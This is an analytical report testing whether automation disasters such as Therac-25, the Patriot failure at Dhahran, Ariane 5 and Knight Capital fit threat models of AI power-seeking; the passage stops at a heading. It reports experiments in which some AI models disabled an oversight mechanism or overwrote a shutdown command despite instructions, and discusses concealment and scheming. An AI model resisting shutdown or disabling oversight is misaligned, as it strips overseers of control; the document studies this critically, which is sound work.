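# Do historical automation disasters look like goal-directed misbehavior?

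## What would count as goal-directed misbehavior

An automation failure is an accident in which a machine doing work that people have handed over to it causes harm or loss. Failures since the 1980s include the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 and Knight Capital's trading losses in 2012. More recent ones involve AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. A separate, more philosophical literature is about how very capable AI systems could one day cause a catastrophe. It includes threat models, which are explicit accounts of how a system could come to cause serious harm. In one prominent family of threat models, a capable system seeks resources, resists correction and hides what it does, because doing so helps with almost any goal.

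Past accidents are weak evidence about whether machines tend to seek power unless we can distinguish a system that pursued something by unwanted means from one that merely broke. If machines do have this tendency, some of their past failures might show it. A skeptic who finds no sign of it in four decades of accidents could count that against the threat models, and someone who finds it in the incidents of the last two years could count it in their favor. The rival explanation for any accident is an ordinary fault, meaning a failure that a coding, design, data or management error fully explains, without reference to anything the system was trying to achieve.

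### The claim under test

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." These include drives to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. In the accompanying talk, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that a chess-playing robot, unless it is designed very carefully, will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself and treat any barrier in its way as a problem to solve.

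In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. He distinguished final goals, which an agent values for themselves, from instrumental goals, which it values for what they lead to. The thesis is that certain instrumental goals make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most people file a tax return because trouble with the tax office would interfere with their other goals, and nobody says they have a drive to file. The phrase "instrumental drive" is still convenient if it means only a tendency to seek what helps with almost any goal, such as resources, continued operation or freedom from correction.

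The off switch is the easiest case to follow. Suppose a system has a future goal, and its own later actions would make success more likely. Switching it off would prevent those actions, so keeping the switch out of reach raises the chance of success. A system that picks the action with the best expected result will therefore do this, unless the drawbacks outweigh the benefit. This doesn't require the system to fear death or value its own existence. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a text from Omohundro's website, takes the chess robot example further, arguing that if the roboticist keeps reaching for the plug, stopping the roboticist for good also becomes a subgoal, because nothing in a utility function about chess counts against murder.

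Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reduced the argument to a toy problem in a 2019 public exchange, preserved online as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A nearby human may switch it off, but it has a button that disables the human. Suppose the reward for delivering a cup is 1, and *p* is the chance that the human switches the robot off before it delivers. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it does better by pressing whenever *p* is above zero. If pressing also reduces the reward by *c*, the robot presses only when *p* is larger than *c*.

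Two objections in the same exchange are in effect claims about *c*. The neuroscientist Tony Zador replied that attacking people is risky, because they retaliate. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of the objective. Separately, LeCun argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and anyone can turn it off. In the arithmetic, disabling the button then gains the robot nothing, because it has no delivery left to protect.

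For the argument to apply, a machine must represent its own shutdown as something that could happen, connect that event with failure, have an available action that prevents it, and choose between actions by their expected results. Bostrom wrote that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize instrumental values, and that agents without easy ways of acquiring resources may find the effort not worthwhile. So the thesis, whether or not it is sound, predicts very little about the controller of a medical device from 1985. Omohundro sometimes applied the drives much more widely. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) applies them to any system that is trying to accomplish something, including bacteria and committees, with exceptions only for perverse goals such as turning oneself off, so their scope depends heavily on what counts as "trying."

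### Why "goal" is a slippery word

People freely attribute goals to machines. Bostrom's example is the driver who complains that the car didn't want to start. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this habit into a theory in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which describes three ways of predicting what a chess-playing computer will do. From the physical stance, one works from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one assumes that each part does its job and follows the program. Neither is much use to an opponent, who does better to take the intentional stance. This means treating the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will make the most rational move given the rules and the aim of winning. Dennett added that malfunctions are predictable only from the physical stance, since a player who knows the computer's strategy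 still can't foresee, for example, that the basement will flood.

The intentional stance applies so widely that it is hard to use in studying accidents. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, allowed that it works a little on clams and even on lightning, which an electrician described to him as wanting to find the best way to ground. It also works on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. He excluded the lectern in his lecture hall, because saying that it wants to stay where it is predicts only what everybody already knew, that it will not move. Many accident stories have the same defect. An observer who learns that a machine destroyed a file, and concludes from this that it wanted the file gone, has added nothing to the observation.

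Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter rule, which he called the unity condition. It allows us to explain behavior by wants only when this groups together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Bennett imagined a sea creature that waves its tentacles toward its mouth whenever it meets a trace of a certain chemical. That description covers everything the creature does, so there is no need to say that it wants food. An animal that finds food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, can be said to want food, because the only thing those movements share is that they tend to end in a meal. The thermostat fails the condition because one sentence about temperature and a switch covers everything it does.

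William James made much the same observation in his 1890 *Principles of Psychology*, in a passage reproduced in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever instead of moving around it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it. Romeo can vary his path to a fixed goal, while the filings' path is fixed.

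*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a paper by a group mostly at the AI company DeepMind, turns this intuition into a formal test. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. In the paper's small example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right on ice. It moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left finds it with probability 0.30. If the cheese were instead on the right with probability 0.1, these two probabilities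 would swap, and a mouse that wanted cheese would start going left once it learned of the change. If the mouse still went right, it was not choosing its direction to get the cheese.

By this test, a thermostat alone is not an agent. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on in the cold and make the room colder. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does pass. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most programs produced by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward. The training process adapts to a changed world, while the finished program, with its rules frozen, generally does not. A machine involved in an accident can therefore look as if it was pursuing a goal when that pursuit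 took place earlier, during its design or training.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such test can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every measurement reflects how well a chosen model fits the system. One of their examples replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, so random wandering looks the same as pursuit of the black hole. Similarly, if the harm in a crash would have happened whatever the software did, the harm is not evidence that the software was aiming for it.

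Their other main objection is that behavior often doesn't show how specific a goal is. A mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. An AI agent that falsifies a test result might be aiming for a working program, a passing score, or merely a finished conversation, and a single episode will often fit all three. This seriously limits what we can say about *which* goal a system had. It is less of a problem for the weaker claim that the system changed its conduct to keep some outcome within reach, and that claim is usually enough for sorting accidents. Behavior therefore counts here as goal-directed if it changes with the circumstances in ways that still lead to some outcome, and stops once that outcome is reached.

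### Five signs

No standard method exists for applying that definition to real incidents. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established methodology for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. The following checklist was written for this report and borrows from the philosophers and computer scientists above.

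- Adaptation: the system changes its route when something blocks it, and stops when it is done.
- Instrumental steps: the system takes actions that have value to it only because they help it to reach something else.
- Acquisition: the system gains access or resources that nobody gave it.
- Resistance: the system acts to keep people from stopping or correcting it.
- Concealment: the system hides what it has done or is doing.

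Adaptation and instrumental steps are evidence of goal-directedness, whether the goal is good or bad. Acquisition, resistance and concealment are the dangers described in the threat models.

Adaptation is the easiest sign of a goal to over-interpret. Plenty of ordinary software tries a second server when the first one fails, because a programmer wrote that rule. Under Bennett's condition, if a short list of rules of the form "on this input, do that" covers everything a program does, its flexibility comes from the programmer. The case for a goal is stronger when a system gets around an obstacle that no one had listed. Stopping also needs careful interpretation. Bostrom imagined an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might keep checking the count and gathering resources for further checks, as long as checking carries no penalty. Such an agent is goal-directed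 but never stops, because it can never be completely certain of the count. Failure to stop is therefore only weak evidence against a goal, though stopping promptly at the moment of success is good evidence for one.

An experiment by Arghal and colleagues gives a clear example of an instrumental step. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, travel through a small grid toward a goal square, one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way and a key lay elsewhere on the grid, the model collected the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs. The model read each grid from its prompt and, without retraining, behaved differently when the key's effect on the world changed, which is close to the criterion Kenton and colleagues set.

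In a third version of the grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in about two thirds of runs. It reached the goal 71.4 percent of the time, compared with 75.5 percent on the same grid without a key. An observer who saw only the runs with the key could easily have reported that the model hoards keys. The researchers call the key a distractor, and the comparison between grids supports their view that the model was drawn to an object that looked like part of a task. When an AI agent is found with credentials or computing power it didn't need, this kind of distraction is one of the explanations to rule out before concluding that the agent acquired them for a purpose.

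Researchers have written about concealment in the most detail, because it is part of the definition of scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals (goals that depart from what a system's developers or users intend). *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critical review from the UK AI Security Institute, breaks scheming into several claims. One is that the system knows its goals differ from those that people want and uses subterfuge to avoid revealing them. By that standard, calling something concealment requires some reason to think that the hiding depended on who might find out. A missing log entry is not enough, and neither is a false report from a program that has no accurate record of what it did.

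Summerfield and colleagues compare current research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those researchers collected striking anecdotes but rarely asked whether a more mundane process could explain them. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without knowing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was a sixteen-sign request for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the field was misled in large part because researchers didn't state the mundane hypothesis in advance. For machines, that hypothesis is usually an ordinary fault, and an investigator ought to test it first.

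### A thermostat, a chess program and a stuck loop

A thermostat does stop when it is done, turning off the boiler at the set temperature, but it has only one way to heat the room. If someone opens a window, it runs the boiler for longer, and if the boiler breaks, it keeps closing the same switch to no effect. This is partial adaptation at best, and the thermostat shows none of the other signs. Dennett imagined giving it eyes to see people shivering and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition would give it more ways to keep the room warm, and a list of its rules would explain less of what it did.

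A chess program does much better. If its opponent blocks one line of attack, it finds another, and it stops at checkmate. It also takes instrumental steps constantly. In Dennett's example, a computer doesn't capture a knight because the exchange would lose it a rook several moves later. It captures pieces, but the rules of chess allow this, so it isn't acquisition in the checklist's sense. It sets traps, but on a board that both players can see, so this is hardly concealment. It does nothing about its off switch. An ordinary chess program searches through positions of pieces, which don't represent whether the program is running, so it can't select for futures in which it stays on.

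Omohundro's chess robot is a different machine from the chess program. In his talk he claimed that the argument covers almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, including all those under discussion at the conference, once learning and self-improvement have run their course. He also assumed "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions." Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a dismissive blog post from a project at Utrecht University, takes Omohundro's paper to be about existing kinds of AI. The chess program is a plain counterexample on that reading, but on Omohundro's own reading it just hasn't learned and improved itself enough for the argument to apply. Either way, it shows that a machine can pursue a goal with great skill and have no instrumental drive, as long as the world it plans over is small enough.

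Suppose a program is meant to send one request to a server, wait for the answer and quit, but the programmer has forgotten the line that records the answer. The program therefore repeats the request thousands of times a minute, and within an hour it has taken up most of the machine's memory. The cancel button doesn't work, because nothing inside the loop checks for it. The flood of messages has also pushed older entries out of the log. To the person on duty, this may look like acquisition, resistance and concealment, and it is the most alarming of the three machines. But the program keeps sending requests after the answer arrives, and it continues even if someone unplugs the network cable. This is an ordinary fault, because the missing line explains all of the program's behavior, and that behavior doesn't depend on what it achieves.

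Acquisition, resistance and concealment therefore count as evidence only alongside adaptation or instrumental steps. An investigator has to show that the system took the memory because the memory was useful for something, or that it would have left the cancel button alone if the button had done something else. For old control software, reading the code can often settle this. A language model has no comparable list of rules to read, so the evidence has to come from logs of what it tried after each obstacle, any reasoning it wrote down, and reruns under changed conditions.

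### Forbidden means and drives

A system can show all five signs while only doing the job it was given. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told a model to pursue a goal, such as more efficient public transport, added that nothing else mattered, and then let it learn that its developers wanted something else. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism. This was both resistance and an instrumental step, but the prompt had supplied the goal and its priority. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish capability, what a system is able to do, from propensity, what it tends to do without instruction. This kind of experiment gives more evidence of capability than of propensity.

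Another experiment they report is harder to interpret. Models working through a series of math problems were told midway to shut down, and some overwrote the shutdown command, in some cases despite an explicit instruction not to. They may have done so to remove an obstacle to finishing the problems, or because they had a broader tendency to stay in operation, and the logs of a single run would look the same in both cases.

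LeCun's remark about the coffee suggests how to distinguish resistance that serves only the assigned task from resistance by a system that values its survival for its own sake. The first kind should vanish once the task is finished, or if the shutdown is rescheduled to a time when it wouldn't interfere with the task. The second kind would persist even then. An instrumental drive in Omohundro's sense lies between these, because it is a tendency to take the same protective step under many different tasks, whenever that step helps. The boundary also depends on the kind of work. A robot with a standing order for coffee always has another cup to deliver, so there may never be a time when anyone can safely turn it off.

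An AI system can do harm by using forbidden means even if it has no instrumental drive. Russell's robot disables a human being to fetch one cup of coffee, and it has no drive beyond that errand. An incident in which an AI agent breaks a rule to complete its assignment is evidence that such systems take forbidden instrumental steps. Showing an instrumental drive requires giving the system other assignments and checking whether it seeks the same things again.

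## Control software, 1985 to 1996: Therac-25, the Patriot missile and Ariane 5

Control software reads sensors and keyboards and sends commands to motors, magnets or engine nozzles. Programmers write its responses in advance, so an investigator with the code and the right inputs can often show exactly why it did what it did. Three of the best-documented control software failures are the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, the Patriot battery that missed an incoming missile at Dhahran and the loss of the first Ariane 5. All three were ordinary faults, but some of their details would look sinister in a shorter account, and the Ariane's computer was in fact steering toward a target when the rocket broke up.

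### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a medical accelerator that fired a beam of electrons to destroy tumors. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

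The machine had two modes. For shallow tumors, it spread an electron beam over the treatment area. For deeper ones, it aimed a much stronger beam at a target that converted the electrons into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode, so the machine was safe only if the turntable's position matched the beam settings. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks enforced this match. AECL did not duplicate all of that hardware on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from code that dated back to 1972. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in a hundred billion, with no justification.

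On March 21, 1986, at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when the prescription called for "e," electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within 8 seconds. According to Leveson and Turner, when the cursor first reached the bottom line, the program marked data entry as complete, loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began setting the magnets that bend the beam, which took about 8 seconds. It should have kept checking for edits during that time, but the check depended on a marker in memory that the delay routine cleared at the end of its first short pass, so the program missed any later edit. A separate routine read the corrected letter and moved the turntable to the electron position. The screen and the turntable now matched the prescription, but the beam still had its X-ray settings, and no part of the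 program compared the turntable position with the beam settings.

The operator turned on the beam. The machine stopped almost at once, displayed "Malfunction 54," which the center's manuals did not explain, and reported a dose of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. She was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed "P" for proceed, and the machine fired again. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, instead of the prescribed 180, delivered in less than a second over a spot about a centimeter across. The patient died of complications five months later. On April 11 the same sequence of keystrokes led to a fatal overdose for a second patient. The center's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator and practiced the edit until he could produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer could reproduce it only after Hager explained that he had to type faster.

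The last of the six overdoses, in Yakima, Washington, on January 17, 1987, came from a different error. During setup, one routine ran several hundred times, each time adding 1 to a counter called Class3. As Leveson and Turner describe it, any value other than zero made the program check the turntable before allowing the beam. The counter was a single byte, so on every 256th pass it rolled over from 255 to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" at that moment, with the turntable still in position for the light used to line up the patient. AECL's measurements suggest that the patient received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. The repair set Class3 to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding 1.

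In the Tyler accident, the machine carried on with the uncorrected setting because the operator had typed her correction too quickly. From the console this resembled resistance, but the program would have lost an equally quick change to any other mode or energy, and it accepted the same correction when she made it slowly. The machine also stopped itself after each burst and restarted only when a person pressed a key, so it was not resisting shutdown. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, an operator restarted it four times because the display kept showing "no dose." The patient had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

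Those false readings are the best candidate for concealment. Leveson and Turner write that the software "lied" to the operators, though they put the word in quotation marks. The readings came from ion chambers, sensors in the beam that saturate when the radiation is too dense and then indicate a low dose. The program had no accurate figure to hide, and it would have displayed the same 6 units with nobody at the console.

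People did withhold information. After the March accident, Hager asked AECL whether it knew of any other overexposures. By his account, its staff said it knew of none, although the company had investigated the Hamilton injury seven months earlier. After an overdose at the Yakima hospital in December 1985, AECL had also told the hospital that an overdose was impossible and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's staff even x-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes of the burn.

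The software of the older Therac-20 also contained the Tyler error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it. He traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings, which triggered the error. The machine's protective circuits then kept the beam from turning on. AECL had chosen to leave such circuits out of the Therac-25, where the same error was lethal.

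### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

The Patriot is an American air-defense system that detects incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, the Patriot battery protecting the air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not engage an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer calculated time.

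After the radar picks up something that might be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. It then processes only what the radar detects in an area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer treats it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. An error in the time therefore moves the range gate away from the missile.

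The battery's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which the computer multiplied by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is 0.000110011001100..., a string of digits that never ends, much as one third never ends in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it had to cut the string off. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), showed that GAO's figures fit a value cut off after 23 digits, which is too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about 0.0000000954. After 100 hours the clock had counted 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second. The accumulated error was therefore

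3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

GAO calculated the effect for several running times:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a Scud traveling at about 2,000 meters per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere in the report, the last figure would be about 575 meters, but the Scud would still have been far outside the range gate. Israeli data showed a shift of 20 percent after 8 hours, and Army officials said that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The shift grows in proportion to time, so a battery would reach that limit after about 20 hours and a shift of 250 percent after 100 hours.

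Skeel noticed a gap in this explanation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are slightly short by the same proportion, subtracting one from the other cancels nearly all of the error. The interval should have been wrong by only 0.0001 percent. He learned that when programmers adapted the software to track fast ballistic missiles, they had added a more accurate way of converting clock time, but only in some of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the full 0.343-second error remained and the battery missed the Scud.

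The Army had several chances to prevent this. The Israeli data arrived on February 11, and on February 16 the Patriot Project Office released corrected software. On February 21 it warned users against "very long run times" without saying how long that was, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. Turning the battery off and on again would have reset the clock and taken 60 to 90 seconds.

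None of the five signs appears here, not even adaptation. The computer updated its predictions as new radar data came in, but nothing in GAO's account suggests that it widened its search when the Scud failed to appear in the range gate, which is where adaptation would be most expected. A human operator who had just seen a missile on the screen and wanted to stop it would surely have looked a little to one side. It is also uncertain how much harm the clock error caused. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so the error is a better explanation for the battery's failure to engage the missile than for the deaths.

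### Ariane 5 Flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on June 4, 1996, from Kourou in French Guiana. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The independent Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, investigated for about five weeks. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the board's report, traces the failure back to software from the older Ariane 4.

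An inertial reference system measured which way the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. It had two units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. They sent their measurements to the on-board computer, which ran the flight program and swiveled the engine nozzles to steer. Before launch, each unit also had to align itself by finding the vertical and north. This calculation assumes the rocket is standing still at a known place, so its results are meaningless after lift-off.

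The alignment routine nevertheless ran for about 40 seconds into the flight. Engineers had asked for this more than ten years earlier, in case someone halted an Ariane countdown in the last few seconds. Realigning the units from scratch takes 45 minutes or more, and a short launch window might close in that time. If the routine kept running for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode, the ground crew could stop the countdown and restart it quickly. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the rocket would share software with Ariane 4. The Board supposed that engineers had thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

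The routine calculated the horizontal bias, an indicator of alignment precision that is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold values no larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4 the bias never came close to this limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the bias exceeded the limit 36.7 seconds after the start of main engine ignition.

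The programmers had known that conversions like this could fail and had identified seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because the computer had a workload limit of 80 percent and they reasoned that these three values were either physically limited or well within a safe margin. That reasoning was correct for Ariane 4. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the three against trajectory data, and the project partners had jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification.

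The unprotected error destroyed the rocket because of the rule for handling errors, even though the calculation that failed no longer served any purpose. On any exception, a unit had to report the failure, save a record of it in memory and shut down its processor. This makes sense for random hardware faults, because the other unit can take over. But both units ran the same program on nearly the same measurements, and the active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds after the standby unit, for the same reason. The hardware had not failed. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wrote that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it."

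With both units off, the on-board computer had no usable source of guidance. The active unit had sent a diagnostic pattern meant to describe the failure, but the on-board computer read it as attitude data showing that the rocket was far off its planned direction. The computer swung the nozzles of the two boosters to their extreme position, and shortly afterward the main engine's nozzle too. The rocket turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees, and the forces pulled the boosters away from the main stage. This triggered the self-destruct system, as its designers intended. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) puts the loss at about 370 million dollars and the delay to the program at a year.

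### Steering toward a target on false data

Ariane 5's on-board computer comes closest to having a goal of all the machinery in these three accidents. It compared the attitude the sensors reported with the attitude in the flight plan and moved the nozzles to close the gap. If a gust had pushed the rocket to one side, the computer would have steered the other way and eased off once the rocket was back on course. It was still doing this job as the rocket broke up. The Board found that it ordered "a large correction for an attitude deviation that had not occurred."

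The computer adapted in the way a thermostat does, by varying its commands to keep a number near a set value. For the first half minute, this also kept the rocket on course. When the number no longer matched the rocket's actual motion, the computer kept correcting the number. If someone had crossed the connections to the nozzles, the computer would have made each error worse, like the thermostat with the rewired heater. By the test of Kenton and colleagues, therefore, the engineers were aiming at a straight flight and the computer was not.

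If the active inertial unit failed, the computer could switch to the standby. A programmer had specified this response in advance, although it looks more like flexibility, and no other programmed response helped when the standby was off as well. Better options existed. Le Lann pointed out that the on-board computer could have screened out bad data by comparing several units and taking the majority value, and the Board recommended that the units keep sending their best estimates after an error instead of going silent. A program looking for ways to keep the rocket flying might have tried to estimate the rocket's attitude from the last good reading.

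The other four signs are even harder to find. The computer took no step whose value lay in making a later step possible, and it gained no resources or access. The alignment routine did use processor time after it had stopped being useful, but only because its timer was fixed at 50 seconds. The diagnostic pattern reported the unit's failure, which is the opposite of concealment. The inertial units switched themselves off when the rocket most needed them, rather than resisting shutdown, and the launcher then self-destructed. Omohundro's chess robot would have protected itself, but this contrast isn't evidence against his argument, because the units executed a fixed shutdown instruction without comparing the alternatives.

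The Board blamed specification and design errors in the software. Le Lann, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, replied that the software had carried out its calculation correctly and that the real faults lay in the engineering of the whole system, where nobody had worked out how large the horizontal bias could become. He argued that if the engineers had built the conversion into a chip with the same amount of space, the flight would have failed in the same way and the Board would have called it a hardware error. The two accounts assign responsibility differently, but in both, human decisions made before the launch completely explain the failure.

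### How much the investigators could prove

Ariane has the most complete evidence of the three. Searchers recovered both inertial units near the launch pad. Investigators read from the units' memory what had happened at the moment of failure, and the code was consistent with it. Engineers then ran the units' software on a computer with the trajectory data from the flight, and it failed through the same chain of events. If the same program fails in the same way whenever it gets the same inputs, a hidden goal adds nothing to the explanation. The planned repairs also fit the diagnosis. In its press release *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency (ESA) promised to switch off the alignment routine after lift-off and to stop the processors from shutting down when they detected a fault.

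The evidence on the Patriot is thinner. The system had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders had decided against portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. GAO relied on Army analyses, read the tracking programs and their machine instructions, and checked the correction by doing the key calculations itself. This work shows that a battery running for 100 hours would search for a Scud in the wrong place, but there is no detailed recording of what the Dhahran battery did that night.

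The record of Therac-25 has the largest gaps. *Medical Devices*, Leveson's later retelling of the case, notes that nobody ever officially investigated it. The two known errors account for only three of the six overdoses, and Leveson and Turner write that there is no way to tell which errors caused the others. AECL blamed the Hamilton overdose on a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It then announced that its repair had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude." An official at the US Food and Drug Administration later concluded that the counter error from Yakima had probably caused the Hamilton overdose.

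It is unknown which mistake burned which patient in those three unexplained accidents, but a goal is very unlikely to explain them, given how the machine worked. The program ran on a small computer with 32K of memory, and Leveson and Turner could list its main tasks from AECL's documents. These included monitoring the treatment, controlling the beam and handling the keyboard and screen. The same list shows that several tasks could read and change shared data without proper coordination, which caused the timing errors.

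The off-switch argument doesn't apply to any of these programs because, as far as the investigators' accounts show, none of them represented the chance that someone might turn it off or compared possible futures. The Therac-25 program tracked prescriptions and machine settings, the Patriot's computer tracked missiles, and Ariane's tracked the rocket's attitude. The Therac-25 program also controlled its own pauses and what its operators saw on the screen, so it had the means to resist being stopped and to hide information, but nothing in it could select those actions for those purposes. Feedback control was the only sign of a goal that these designs could produce, because it requires only a measurement, a set value and a rule for reducing the difference between them.

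## Trading software, 2010 to 2012: the Flash Crash and Knight Capital

A fault in trading software can leave its owner with billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares, which looks much more like acquisition than anything a radiation machine or a rocket could do. This happened to the American brokerage Knight Capital in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. Knight's losses came from its own software, and regulators could explain them step by step. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about twenty minutes while many firms' programs traded with one another. Unlike Knight's software, those programs seem to have done roughly what their owners set them up to do.

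### Knight Capital's runaway orders

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest description of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, settled charges against the firm. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

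The faulty program, SMARS, was an order router. When a customer ordered shares, other parts of Knight's system passed SMARS a "parent" order, and SMARS sent one or more "child" orders to stock exchanges and other trading venues to fill it. An old feature of SMARS, Power Peg, included a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code, so that another application could use it, and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, if something called Power Peg, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was complete.

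In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to open on August 1. The new code was supposed to replace an old feature, Power Peg, and reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on its eight SMARS servers in stages, but a technician missed one of them. Knight didn't require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. The same flag therefore activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

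The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when SMARS processed some orders for pre-market trading. An internal system began emailing a group of employees about a SMARS error described as "Power Peg disabled." It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Once the market opened, the eighth server sent child orders continuously for every flagged order it received, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS. Over about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with unintended holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks. In another 74 stocks it was short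 by about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it didn't have and would need to buy them later. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up over half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

### Why SMARS could pass for an agent

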